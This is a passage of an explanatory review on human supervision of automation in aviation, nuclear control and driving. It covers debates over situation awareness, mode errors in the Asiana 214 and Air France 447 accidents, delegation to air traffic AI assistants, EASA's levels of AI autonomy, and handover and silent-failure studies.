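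The researchers replied that the stuck valve caused trouble throughout the scenario, so operators had to keep thinking about it. They had designed the questionnaire as a simpler substitute for an eye-tracking measure, which had correlated at about .5 with a freeze probe in two earlier studies. Those correlations support the eye-tracking measure rather than the questionnaire. Their point about consistency was stronger, because the 2014 meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect measures of awareness.

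General knowledge can't easily explain the result either, because the same crews worked under all four conditions. Something seems to have improved with automation. Perhaps the operators better understood what mattered, while their knowledge of the current values stayed the same or got worse. Lundberg and Johansson's scale puts these two kinds of awareness at different levels, and the experiment measured only one of them.

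Another objection was that the researchers had not measured routine performance, so they had tested only part of the lumberjack effect. An earlier experiment at the French utility EDF partly fills this gap. Jamieson and Skraaning report that automated procedures made routine work more efficient, with no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, judging by the statistics, the experiment had only six participants. Most were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system.

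Sample size was a problem in the main experiment too. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, roughly 1.2 standard deviations. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that this may have weakened the experiment and added data from two more scenarios. They estimated the statistical power of the new analysis at 94 per cent and again found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70).

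This makes a very large effect less likely, but a high p-value is not evidence of no effect. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who commented on the dispute, recommended Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of "no effect" would be evidence for it. The authors were wary of Bayes factors because the result can depend on subjective starting assumptions.

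The two sides also disagreed about the crews' own ratings. Wickens and colleagues thought these deserved more weight because the questions were directly about being out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the crews may simply have found the automation unfamiliar or disliked it. Anyone who distrusts SART has reason to be cautious about these ratings too. But Loft has a point that experienced operators often know when an extra problem would be too much for them, even if they coped this time.

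### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument about the broken valve led to a wider one. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly, as a fault in the automation alone, or too broadly, as anything it does that people don't expect. They propose three main categories:

- **Elementary failures:** part of the automation stops working, for example because it loses power.
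- **Systemic failures:** the automation works as programmed but something connected to it goes wrong, such as the faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX.
- **Interaction breakdowns:** the design does not suit the people using it, for example because it hides which mode the automation is in.

Under this scheme, the stuck valve that halted the automated procedure can count as an automation failure. Fifteen commentaries followed in 2024. In one of them, van Paassen and colleagues set out their own four classes and argued that what matters to operators is losing the automation's support, wherever the fault lies.

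Endsley thought the scheme mixed up causes and effects. She also pointed out that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted this second criticism and said they were already running simulator studies of systemic failures. If people respond the same way to each kind, the broken valve was a fair test. Otherwise, results from one kind of failure don't show how people respond to another.

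Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, was more concerned about blame. Labels such as "automation failure" and "human performance challenges" lead investigators to focus on the technology or the operator, respectively, and they may then overlook an organisation that failed to test the whole system. She suggested giving one event several labels. For example, an operator's unfamiliarity with the automation may come from both poor training and a confusing interface.

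The commentaries also showed that existing experiments vary little. Kanaan and Donmez matched 93 failures from driving studies to the categories. In 82 of them the automation had entered an unexpected or hidden mode, and only two were systemic. Loft added that experimenters, himself included, usually make automation fail at random, so participants can't learn when to expect trouble. Professionals, by contrast, often know which conditions their automation handles badly.

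Endsley defended the original prediction partly with accident records. In a list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, she classed 58 per cent as cases in which the crew had poor awareness or were out of the loop. This shows that trained crews can have such problems, but not that more automation makes them more common, because the list leaves out the flights on which crews coped. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection also applies to classifying accidents afterwards, unless there is separate evidence of what the crew knew.

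She also argued that automation only makes these problems more likely, so a few studies that did not find them do not refute the prediction. This is reasonable, but defenders of the prediction need to say how much more likely, and in what conditions. Otherwise they can attribute any negative result to a good display or a lack of competing tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning went too far when they concluded from such limited evidence that the model is of little use to designers. Wickens and colleagues called the model's relevance to real work an open question, which still seems right.

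### A study that could settle it

A better experiment would use licensed crews and compare at least three arrangements: manual work, automation that analyses the situation, and automation that also chooses what to do. The researchers would include a plant fault that the automation handles correctly and a case in which the automation gives wrong advice without warning. They would measure performance during routine work and after each failure. Shortly before the failure, they would freeze the simulation and ask the crew about current values, what those values meant, and what kind of situation they thought they were in. Some crews would have no freezes, to check whether the questions themselves made people more alert.

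Both sides would have to agree beforehand on the ranking of the arrangements, which is difficult in a real plant. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six scenarios from a 1998 experiment by how much automation was active, they found that almost any order was possible, depending on what they counted. The two sides would also have to agree on the smallest effect that would matter in practice, so that a negative result could count as evidence.

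The main obstacle is the number of crews needed. A failure can completely surprise a crew only once, so each crew can provide only one fully realistic test. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a large difference (0.8 standard deviations) between two arrangements, researchers would need 26 crews for each. With three people per crew, that is 156 licensed operators, and detecting a medium-sized difference would take more than twice as many. No single laboratory is likely to recruit that many, but nuclear operators already return to simulators for regular training, so several plants could add the same surprise failure to their sessions and pool the results.

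## How automation changes what the operator must know

Questions that measure awareness well in manual work may not cover what the operator needs to know once automation takes over. An air traffic controller could report the heading of every aircraft without knowing that the software choosing those headings stopped receiving weather reports ten minutes ago.

With automation, an air traffic controller decides on limits and goals rather than on individual aircraft. She also has to keep track of the software and make new decisions, such as whether to leave a conflict to it.

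### From single aircraft to limits

Suppose an air traffic controller has to stop a stream of arrivals from overloading the next sector. Working by hand, she gives each aircraft a speed or a turn, so she needs to know where it is, how fast it is flying, and how quickly it can slow down. If software spaces the aircraft, she sets a limit, such as 30 an hour, and needs to know how many aircraft the next sector can take, how much delay the limit will cause, and which flights should be exempt.

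She also has to think further ahead. She can see within a minute or so whether a turn is working, but a limit may take twenty minutes to show its full effect. By the time she sees that she chose badly, more aircraft are already on their way.

Operators seldom move up a level permanently. Lundberg and Johansson point out that people may want to step in at any of the six levels. They might tell the system that a flight is an emergency transport (level 6), change its goals (5) or priorities (4), choose another type of plan (3), adjust how it carries the plan out (2), or change the resources it has (1). In their design for drone traffic, the operator can limit traffic in a whole district, but she can also overrule the automation's refusals one drone at a time, and while doing so she needs to know about individual drones again.

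### The automation as a second process

Lundberg and Johansson observe that automation is sometimes something the operator monitors and adjusts, and sometimes acts more like a member of the team. Either way, she has to know something about it as well as about the traffic. What she needs to know about the spacing software might include the following.

| What to know | Question | How ignorance could cause trouble |
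|---|---|---|
| Mode | Is the software controlling speeds or only giving advice? | She waits for it to slow an aircraft, but it is only advising |
| Plan | Which aircraft will it slow down next? | She turns an aircraft that the software is about to slow |
| Limits | What can it not handle? | She relies on it in a thunderstorm, but it assumes that aircraft follow their planned routes |
| Inputs | What information is it using? | It works from an old wind forecast, so its spacing is wrong |

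A controller can learn the software's limits in training, as part of her mental model, because they rarely change. The mode, the plan and the inputs may change during a shift. Even if she knows that the software has an advisory mode, she still has to notice when it is on. A label reading "advisory" won't help her much if she never learned what the software does in that mode.

### Mode awareness

In most cars, touching the brake switches off the cruise control. A driver who forgets this may be surprised when the car slows down on the next hill. She knows how to drive and can see the road, but she is wrong about the state of the automation.

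Mode awareness is knowing which state the automation is in and what it will do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied it in airline pilots who used a flight management system, a computer that guides the aircraft along a planned route. Their NASA report (1993) combines a survey of pilots, a simulator experiment on what pilots knew about the system, and a paper called "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?"

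With simpler devices, people usually make mode errors by doing something that would be right in another mode, such as typing a message with caps lock on. Sarter and Woods argued that cockpit automation had created another kind of mode error. The automation can change mode without a direct command, for example when the aircraft reaches a target height or when the pilot moves a different control. The pilot then makes an error of omission by failing to notice that the aircraft is doing something new, and there may be no wrong button press for a colleague to catch.

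*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, traces mode problems to three sources. The operator may misidentify the current mode, not understand how the automation behaves in it, or be unable to predict what the automation will do. A clearer label would only help operators identify the mode. Those who don't understand the automation's behavior may need better training or a simpler design, and those who can't predict it may need a display of coming changes.

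Barshi writes in the aviation safety magazine *HindSight* that researchers have discussed "automation surprises" since the 1980s and that people still struggle with the supervisory role.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

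Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was well above the normal three-degree path, and the pilot flying it tried to descend faster. The sequence in the table comes from the NTSB's summary and *Asiana 214*, an article by the aviation news service AIN.

| What the pilot flying did | Why | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|
| Selected an autopilot mode called flight level change | To descend faster | Began to climb towards 3,000 feet, a height the crew had set earlier |
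| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle | To stop the climb | The autothrottle, which had been controlling speed, switched to a mode called HOLD and stopped controlling it |
| Called for "flight director off" | To follow the airline's procedure for visual approaches | The autothrottle stayed in HOLD |

Each pilot has a flight director, which displays steering guidance. If the crew had turned both off at the same time, as the procedure required, the autothrottle would have left HOLD and could have controlled the speed again. Instead, the aircraft descended with its engines at idle and nothing maintaining its speed.

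The pilot flying knew where the runway was, that he was too high, and what he wanted the aircraft to do, but not that the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed, although the cockpit display showed the mode. The mode's name, "HOLD", may not have helped, since it could easily suggest that the system is holding the speed. According to AIN, the pilot monitoring the approach most likely missed the switch to flight level change mode because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow enough to extend the flaps further.

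But the crew also lost track of the aircraft itself. The NTSB's statement of probable cause, which the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, includes the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed and their delay in abandoning the landing after they realised they were too low and too slow. The airspeed indicator works the same way in every mode, so a pilot who had checked it could have added power without knowing what HOLD meant. But a pilot who thinks the autothrottle is controlling the speed has less reason to check, so the crew's false belief about the automation probably led them to lose track of their airspeed.

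According to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), Asiana argued that the crew had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough, and that the autothrottle's designers should have made it do so even after a pilot put it in HOLD. The NTSB partly agreed. Its list of contributing factors included the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had not described well enough, and it thought this had made a mode error more likely.

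*Operational Factors*, an NTSB staff presentation, notes that Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible and that its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The investigators judged that the pilot flying was experienced but lacked critical flying skills, and that more manual flying would help pilots cope.

More manual flying would probably strengthen a pilot's habit of watching the speed, but it would not teach him what the autothrottle does when he pulls the levers back in flight level change mode. Asiana's pilots seem to have needed training in both, because automation had weakened an old skill and also required them to learn how its modes behave.

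### Whether to delegate

With automation, operators must also make decisions about the automation itself. In Sweden, en-route air traffic control (the control of aircraft between airports) faces more traffic and a predicted staff shortage, so researchers there are looking for work that controllers could hand to software. In *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025) had controllers try a prototype assistant in a simulator and then discuss it in a workshop.

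Only five people took part in the study, one of them online with a limited role and another only in the design session. Two controllers tested the first two concepts. The three people on site were two controllers, with 25 and 35 years' experience, and someone who had trained as a controller but never worked as one.

In the first concept, the assistant contacted the controller from another sector to coordinate a route close to the border. In the second, it offered to take charge of one aircraft and resolve its conflicts with three others. Both showed the aircraft's routes and the conflict zone on the screen, with text boxes for the controller's replies. Each box had a timer, and if the controller did not reply in time, the assistant took a default action. Letting the timer run out was therefore also a decision, and a controller who did so needed to know the default action.

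The first concept used a variant of the Reduced Autonomy Workspace, a design for cooperation between operators and automation. The participants thought that the concept could work but that it gave too much detail. The traffic was in someone else's sector, and they had little interest in it.

They had more serious doubts about the second concept, which they thought gave the wrong details. The conflict was in their own sector, so they would already know about the traffic. Before handing the conflict over to the assistant, they wanted to know which parameters it would consider and how it would respond if one of the other aircraft changed its route.

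A controller can't sensibly decide whether to delegate a conflict without knowing what the assistant will do if the situation changes. Suppose it plans to turn an eastbound aircraft behind a northbound one, and the northbound pilot then asks for a shortcut. If the assistant makes a new plan, the controller can probably carry on with other work. If it keeps to the old plan, she has to notice that the plan no longer works. If it gives the conflict back to her, she has less time to solve it than she had at the start. The participants also worried that they would lose their skills if the assistant handled most conflicts and returned only some of the difficult ones, which is one of Bainbridge's ironies.

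Lundberg and colleagues concluded that designers need to consider which pieces of traffic form an independent process. Participants saw the traffic in the second concept as uncertain and closely connected, so nobody could hand over one aircraft without affecting decisions about the others.

The participants then helped design a third concept around a flight from Norway to Poland. A direct route is preferred, but a restricted area blocks it at first, and it can take up to 30 minutes before the aircraft can turn. The controller tells the assistant to watch for when the direct route clears the restricted area. When it does, the assistant alerts her and opens an existing tool for finding conflicts. She then needs about ten seconds to check that no other aircraft is in the way.

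The controllers trusted the assistant to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts. Lundberg and colleagues suggest two explanations. The controllers may have extended to the assistant their trust in the existing tools it operated, or they may have been more cautious about conflicts because avoiding them is a safety goal, while shortening a route is an efficiency goal. The results fit both explanations. The study also did not measure awareness, and other controllers might well have reacted differently. Still, it is a clear example of designers displaying the process when the operators needed to know about the assistant.

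After delegating a task, the operator has to keep deciding whether to intervene. If the automation selects a route she would not have chosen, she has to judge whether it is unsafe or merely different from hers. She must also know what her override will do. The Asiana pilot overrode a climb he did not want, but the way he did it put the autothrottle into HOLD.

### When the automation gives the orders

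Sometimes the operator has almost nothing left to decide, as when a pilot receives a command to pull up from a ground proximity warning system. Lundberg and Johansson call this a reversal of roles.

A pilot who hears the warning has to recognise it, know the escape manoeuvre by heart, and be able to tell when the danger is over. She must have learned nearly all of this before the flight, because there is no time to work it out. She doesn't need to know which hill is ahead or how the system detected it. Some procedures let her decide, in daylight, to treat the warning as a caution if she can clearly see that there is no danger.

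Other people may also need to know that the roles have changed. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. The controller told one crew to descend just as their collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb. They obeyed the controller. The other aircraft's system had instructed its crew to descend, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. The controller was still directing the aircraft without knowing what the two systems had instructed the crews to do.

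Roles can also change less abruptly. Drogoul and Palanque's article on AI in air traffic management describes arrangements in which people and automation share control or the system takes the lead. They add that safety-critical work requires very high reliability, which they think AI has not yet achieved.

Lundberg and Johansson consider having the automation monitor the operator. When a tower controller clears an aircraft to land, software could infer that she should have checked the runway. It could then compare records of where she looked with what its own sensors had detected, which might reveal a vehicle she had missed. However, they warn that different tasks can involve similar gaze patterns, so the software may not be able to identify which task she is doing.

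A controller who works with such a system has to know what it means when the system gives no alert. If she takes the lack of an alert as confirmation that the runway is clear, when the software couldn't interpret her glances, the extra check has reduced safety.

### Control over what?

A scale of automation shows how much authority a machine has, but not what that authority covers. Lundberg, Duchevet and Spyrou contrast a system that can only keep a vehicle in its lane with one that can adapt to new situations. Both might act without human approval, but their supervisors would need to know very different things.

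Their 2026 article therefore combines levels of automation with the six levels of cognitive control in a matrix. This lets an analyst ask "control over what?" as well as "who has control?" Part of such a matrix might look like this for an air traffic assistant. (The examples are invented.)

| What the decision is about | The assistant advises | The assistant acts and the controller can override it |
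|---|---|---|
| A frame (level 6) | Suggests that a silent aircraft has a radio failure | Treats the aircraft as having a radio failure and clears other traffic out of its way |
| A trade-off (level 4) | Recommends accepting more delay to reduce crowding | Changes the limit on arriving traffic |
| One route (level 2) | Proposes a turn | Sends the turn to the aircraft |

From left to right in the table, the controller has less time to disagree with the assistant and more need to know what it is about to do. From bottom to top, a mistake affects more of the traffic and is harder to see. For example, she can check a turn by looking at two aircraft, but to check whether an aircraft has a radio failure, she has to consider other reasons for its silence.

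For the other dimension, the Swedish study of the digital assistant used a scale from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA has since revised its guidance, and the first two columns below follow the version it presented to aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026). The last column is an inference about awareness and does not come from EASA.

| EASA level | What the AI does | What the person mainly needs to know |
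|---|---|---|
| 0. Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the user and no link to a decision | Little about the AI, unless its output reaches her some other way |
| 1. Augmentation and assistance | Supports the user in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | What the advice is based on and what it leaves out |
| 2. Cooperation or collaboration | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight | What the AI is doing now, what it will do next and how to stop it |
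| 3. Advanced automation | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | When to step in, and what has happened so far |

Each of the top three levels has two parts. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises EASA's draft, level 2A is cooperation, in which the AI helps the user reach her own goal. At 2B, the user and the AI share a goal and awareness of the situation. At 3A, a person watches from a distance and steps in when the system alerts her, and at 3B nobody is involved. A person at 3A may know very little about the situation until the alert arrives, so the alert has to include much of the information she needs.

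The details of the level 3 guidance could still change, because it comes from a draft that EASA (2026) released in June and opened to comments until 12 August. Binding rules are further off. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to comments on its first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI and planned a second proposal to apply those rules to particular areas of aviation.

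EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. To answer that for a level 2 assistant, regulators would have to know what the assistant controls, which they can't tell from its EASA level alone.

Lundberg and colleagues applied the matrix to six aviation assistants in online workshops, analysing one key scenario for each. The six were probably those of HAIKU, the European research project that developed the matrix. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's report to the European Commission, lists two assistants for pilots, one for startling events and one for planning routes. Of the other four, one helps coordinators of urban air traffic, one helps tower controllers with routine tasks, one analyses airport safety data, and one monitors the risk of infection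 inside airports.

Most of the six spanned several levels of automation. The levels of cognitive control helped to show where in that range the person and the AI did their main work. A single label such as "level 2" may therefore not describe the assistant at every moment. The operator may have to know which level applies now, much as a pilot has to know which mode the autopilot is in. The workshops assessed concepts rather than everyday use, so they could not show whether operators would keep track of the level in practice.

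### Does higher-level control need less attention?

*Applying control abstraction to the design of human–agent teams* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2020) suggests that people need less attention for their decisions when they make fewer and broader ones. Its scheme, the Level of Human Control Abstraction, classifies a system by how detailed the operator's inputs have to be. The scheme's five levels might work as follows for someone flying a camera drone.

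| Level | What the operator might do |
|---|---|
| Direct | Adjust each motor |
| Augmented | Steer with a joystick while software keeps the drone steady |
| Parametric | Set a height, speed and heading |
| Goal-oriented | Choose a place for the drone to fly to |
| Mission-capable | Ask for photographs of every roof in a street |

After analysing several existing systems, Johnson and colleagues suggest that operators need less attention and fewer cognitive resources as their inputs become less detailed. Lundberg and Johansson emphasise that an operator who gives high-level instructions may doubt the automation's competence and want to inspect how it plans to carry them out, which may add a task.

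The two views are compatible, but the time saved depends on how much checking the operator has to do. Suppose a controller spends five seconds a minute on each of ten aircraft, or 50 seconds in all. With an assistant, she spends five seconds a minute on goals, plus four seconds for each aircraft whose plan she checks.

| How often she checks each aircraft | Time spent per minute, including goals |
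|---|---|
| Never | 5 seconds |
| Every ten minutes | 9 seconds |
| Every two minutes | 25 seconds |
| Every minute | 45 seconds |

If she has to check every two minutes to catch faults in time, the assistant still halves her work, but that is much less than the tenfold saving in the first row. An assistant that reliably reported its own faults would let her check less often, but she would have to know which faults it could detect.

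The earlier experiments on automation and workload do not settle the question either, because their results conflict and none directly compared levels of control abstraction.

The Swedish workshop suggests that the saving is likely to be large when the operator delegates one narrow task, done with a tool she already trusts, and can check the result quickly. With the third concept, the controller would deal with the assistant at two moments instead of repeatedly checking for a direct route over as much as half an hour, and she could check the result in ten seconds. The second concept was meant to take over more of the work, but the controllers expected to have to keep watching it, so it might have saved them less.

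Johnson and colleagues also suggest letting operators choose their level of control during the task, which would be useful when an operator wants to steer one drone by hand and leave the rest to software. But each level is also a mode, and the operator has to know which one she is in before she touches the controls.

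## When a decision returns to the operator

An operator who has delegated a task may get it back at a bad moment. Suppose software is spacing the arrivals in an air traffic controller's sector when a thunderstorm forces several aircraft off their planned routes. The software can't handle this, so the controller has to do the spacing herself. The handover has five steps:

1. The need arises. Aircraft begin to leave their routes, and the software's plan stops working.
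2. She notices, either because of an alarm or because something on the screen looks wrong.
3. She rebuilds her picture of the traffic. Ideally she starts with the frame (a storm is blocking the usual routes), moves on to what this means for her goals and plans, and then looks for the aircraft that matter most.
4. She decides what to do.
5. She acts, and the aircraft respond.

The frame tells the operator where to look, but she can't always start with it, because she may notice a strange detail first. Her time also starts running out at the first step, whether or not she has reached the second.

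### A time budget from a driving simulator

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) timed part of this sequence. Forty-eight drivers supervised a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed but sometimes failed to respond to a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The hazard, or a clue to it, first became visible about ten seconds before the collision.

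Sensors on the forearm and calf recorded when the driver's muscles became active. The simulator counted a takeover when she turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way down. The times below are averages, measured from the start of a ten-second window.

| Time | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The hazard, or a clue to it, comes into view | – |
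| 6.7 seconds | Muscles in the driver's arm or leg become active | 6.7 seconds |
| 8.9 seconds | The driver takes over | 2.2 seconds |
| 10 seconds | The car hits the hazard if nobody has intervened | 1.1 seconds |

The longest part by far came before any movement, when drivers had to notice the hazard, understand it and decide what to do. The study can't show how long each of these steps took. For some of the 6.7 seconds, drivers approaching a parked car could not yet see the pedestrian behind it, so that time was not delay. Drivers took control about a second earlier when the hazard was in plain view, and 0.6 seconds later at night than by day. The muscle timings varied greatly between events, and people tense their arms for other reasons, so the division of time before and after movement began is rough.

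The last 1.1 seconds leave little margin. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 15 metres in that time and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking, so the average driver had just enough room to stop if she braked hard at once.

A handover system can do most about the early steps. How it can help depends on how the decision comes back.

| How the decision returns | What tells the operator that it is due | What she has to do first |
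|---|---|---|
| Announced handover | An alarm or a message | Find out what is going on |
| Request she may decline | A question or suggestion | Judge whether it deserves her attention |
| Silent failure | Nothing | Discover that there is a decision to make |

### Announced handovers and Air France 447

*Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) describes an experiment in which people played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. An audio message, "Takeover", then alerted them to take control. This alert gets a driver's attention, but when she looks up from her game, she still doesn't know whether a pedestrian is in the road or the lane markings have ended. A message such as "roadworks, left lane closed" would help her interpret what she sees and know where to look.

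The crew of Air France flight 447 were warned of the handover and had more time than any of these drivers. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its airspeed probes. The readings became unreliable, and the autopilot disconnected with a warning. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It fell into the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

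The pilots knew at once that they had control, and a stall warning sounded repeatedly, but they did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled. We can't be certain what they thought was happening. Raising the nose makes some sense if the aircraft is flying too fast, but a stalled aircraft needs its nose lowered. The instruments that would normally help them tell overspeed from a stall had just given them false readings. Without the right understanding of what was happening, the pilots could not make good use of the minutes they had.

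The French investigators listed "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling" among the contributing causes. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, which quotes their report, treats the crash as an example of skills fading through automation and notes that airline guidelines now recommend regular manual flying. But the investigators' wording suggests that the pilots had never learned this skill, rather than lost it through disuse. More manual flying in ordinary conditions might not have taught it to them. They also needed practice at working out what was wrong when their instruments disagreed.

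### Letting the operator decide when to switch

Some handovers are not urgent, so the operator can choose whether to accept them. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested this for the US Army with 24 of its aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours.

The pilots did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: turning off warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. Software estimated their workload from the combination of tasks in progress. It picked the task whose automation would help most when the estimate rose too high, and picked a task to return to the pilot when the estimate fell too low.

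In half of the ten-minute trials, the software only suggested these changes by turning a switch red or green, and the pilot decided. In the other half, it made the changes itself and the pilot could not override them. Pilots used each method with and without an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a change. The panel also gave pilots some influence over how the software chose changes.

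The researchers froze the simulation to test the pilots' awareness on Endsley's three levels. A score of 1 would be perfect.

| | Suggested, no panel | Suggested, with panel | Imposed, no panel | Imposed, with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Comprehension | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Projection | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Pilots had much better comprehension when they decided on changes themselves than when the software imposed them. They also answered the radio better, with an average score of 69 compared with 44. This supports the report's advice to let pilots choose in normal operation and to keep forced changes for emergencies.

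The benefit for awareness may be narrower than it looks, because one of the comprehension questions was which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and a pilot who had switched the automation herself would remember. Perception was slightly but significantly worse when pilots decided, perhaps because considering suggestions took time.

Vogl and colleagues also recommend hiding the panel during demanding flying because they say it raised workload and harmed projection. Their figures do not support this well. Projection averaged 0.63 with the panel and 0.29 without it. They say the panel made multitasking less efficient, but the scores in their table were better with the panel (0.76 and 0.83) than without (0.62 and 0.64). They had reversed the sign of these scores so that higher numbers meant more workload, and they seem to have then misread the direction. The pilots' own workload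 ratings after each trial were about the same in all four conditions. Only comprehension was clearly better with the panel hidden.

Pilots also watched the automated fuel task less when they had chosen to automate it, giving it about 13 per cent of their looking time compared with 26 per cent when they had not. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-founded trust, but it could equally be complacency, since the automation performed at only about 80 per cent on that task.

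### Asking at the right time and the right level

A request from the automation takes some of the operator's attention even if she declines it. *Reduced autonomy workspace (RAW)* (Nylin, Johansson Westberg and Lundberg, 2022) sets out a way to decide whether, when and how the automation should make a request. The process has four phases: the automation finds that it will soon reach a limit, decides whether and when to consult the operator, receives her response, and carries out the solution.

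In their example, two aircraft at the same height are on course to pass too close to each other. The most efficient solution is to turn one slightly to the right, but this would take it too close to the neighbouring sector. The automation has no authority to arrange an exception with the controller there, so it needs its own controller's help. A left turn would require no exception but would make the flight longer.

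The automation works out the latest moment at which the right turn would still succeed, and subtracts a fixed time for the controller to think and reply. It also avoids asking too early, because the weather or traffic may change and remove the problem. In an invented example, the turn must begin by 12:10, the controller gets two minutes to reply, and the automation never asks more than ten minutes ahead, so it can ask at any point between 12:00 and 12:08. If she is busy until 12:05, it waits until then to ask, but if she is busy until 12:09, it turns the aircraft left without asking.

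The wording of a request matters as much as its timing. If the automation asked only to turn the aircraft right by a certain number of degrees, a level 3 request on Lundberg and Johansson's scale, the controller would have to study the traffic to find out why the turn was useful and what was wrong with it. Nylin and colleagues prefer a level 5 request, in which the automation asks whether the aircraft may fly 1.7 nautical miles closer to the next sector than the rules allow, to solve a conflict in the best way, and adds that it has found no conflicting traffic there.

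In the example, the controller is already working on goals and coordination, so the second version fits what she is doing. She only has to judge whether the shorter route is worth a call to her neighbour. The timing of requests adapts to her workload, but designers fix the level of the requests in advance so she knows what kind of question to expect.

This works only for decisions that the controller can safely ignore. If she doesn't answer, the aircraft flies a few extra miles. Critical situations still need alarms and back-up procedures. The design also assumes that the automation has accurate information about the traffic and can measure how busy she is, perhaps by tracking her eye movements and her use of the system.

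The design has had little testing. Nylin and colleagues ran their example in an air traffic simulator, but they scripted the aircraft's movements because no such automation existed, and did not test it with controllers. Two controllers later tried a variant in the Swedish workshop run by Lundberg and colleagues. Neither study measured whether the design improves awareness, or whether controllers who use it can safely stop monitoring the automation, which is one of its main attractions.

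### Silent failures on the road

Automation can alert the operator only if it detects a problem. In a silent failure, it keeps running without an alert, and the operator has to recognize the decision point herself.

The failures in Wang and colleagues' driving study were of this kind. The car never warned the driver, but some drivers had a head-up display, which overlaid images on their view of the road to show what the car had detected or where it planned to go. Each driver used one of four versions and experienced six failures.

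| Display | What it showed during a failure | Self-rated awareness, compared with no display | Trust, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | – |
| Boxes around detected objects | No box around the hazard | 0.61 points higher, on a scale up to 7 | No significant difference |
| Planned path | A path that ran into the hazard | No significant difference | 15.5 points higher |
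| Boxes and path | Both of these signs | No significant difference | 20.8 points higher |

Drivers took over in time in about 85 per cent of the events analysed. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether they did, but drivers who rated their awareness higher were more likely to take over. A further analysis suggested that all three displays helped indirectly by raising awareness, and Wang and colleagues therefore see this as the main way such displays can work.

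This is hard to accept as it stands because drivers rated their awareness after each failure, when they already knew how it had ended. Success may therefore have raised the ratings, rather than awareness leading to success. With only 12 drivers for each display, the study could also have missed a moderate direct effect. Measuring awareness during a short freeze just before the hazard appeared would have given better evidence.

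The boxes did best for awareness, which is a little surprising because a missing box can't attract attention. A driver has to see a pedestrian before she can notice that the car hasn't detected him. Perhaps the boxes helped by keeping her eyes on the objects around her. Showing the boxes and path together gave lower awareness than showing the boxes alone, possibly because it cluttered the view.

More worryingly, drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car considerably more, even though it was failing to avoid hazards. Greater trust, which designers often want, gives drivers of such a car less reason to watch the road.

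These drivers had also practised one silent failure and then experienced six more in a single drive. Someone whose car has worked perfectly for a year would probably take longer to notice a silent failure.

### Predicting who will catch a missed conflict

In a return to manual, an operator resumes a task after automation fails or hands it back. Air traffic controllers usually have more time than drivers to discover a silent failure, so researchers have tried to use how an operator feels to predict how well she will manage a return to manual a few minutes later.

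In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students direct simulated air traffic in three half-hour sessions. For half of the students, automation resolved conflicts by itself. For the others, it highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, and the students had to judge which ones to separate. Both kinds of automation missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, and no alarm sounded until the aircraft were too close.

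Students with the highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster than those with the more automated system. This fits the lumberjack effect but seems to contradict the earlier experiment by Bowden and colleagues, where people whose highlighting failed were especially likely to miss the conflict. The number of failures may explain the difference. The automation in that experiment failed once for each person, while here it missed one conflict in five, so the students could learn that an aircraft without a highlight might still be in danger. The advantage here was also in speed, and people who resolve conflicts faster don't necessarily notice more of the failures.

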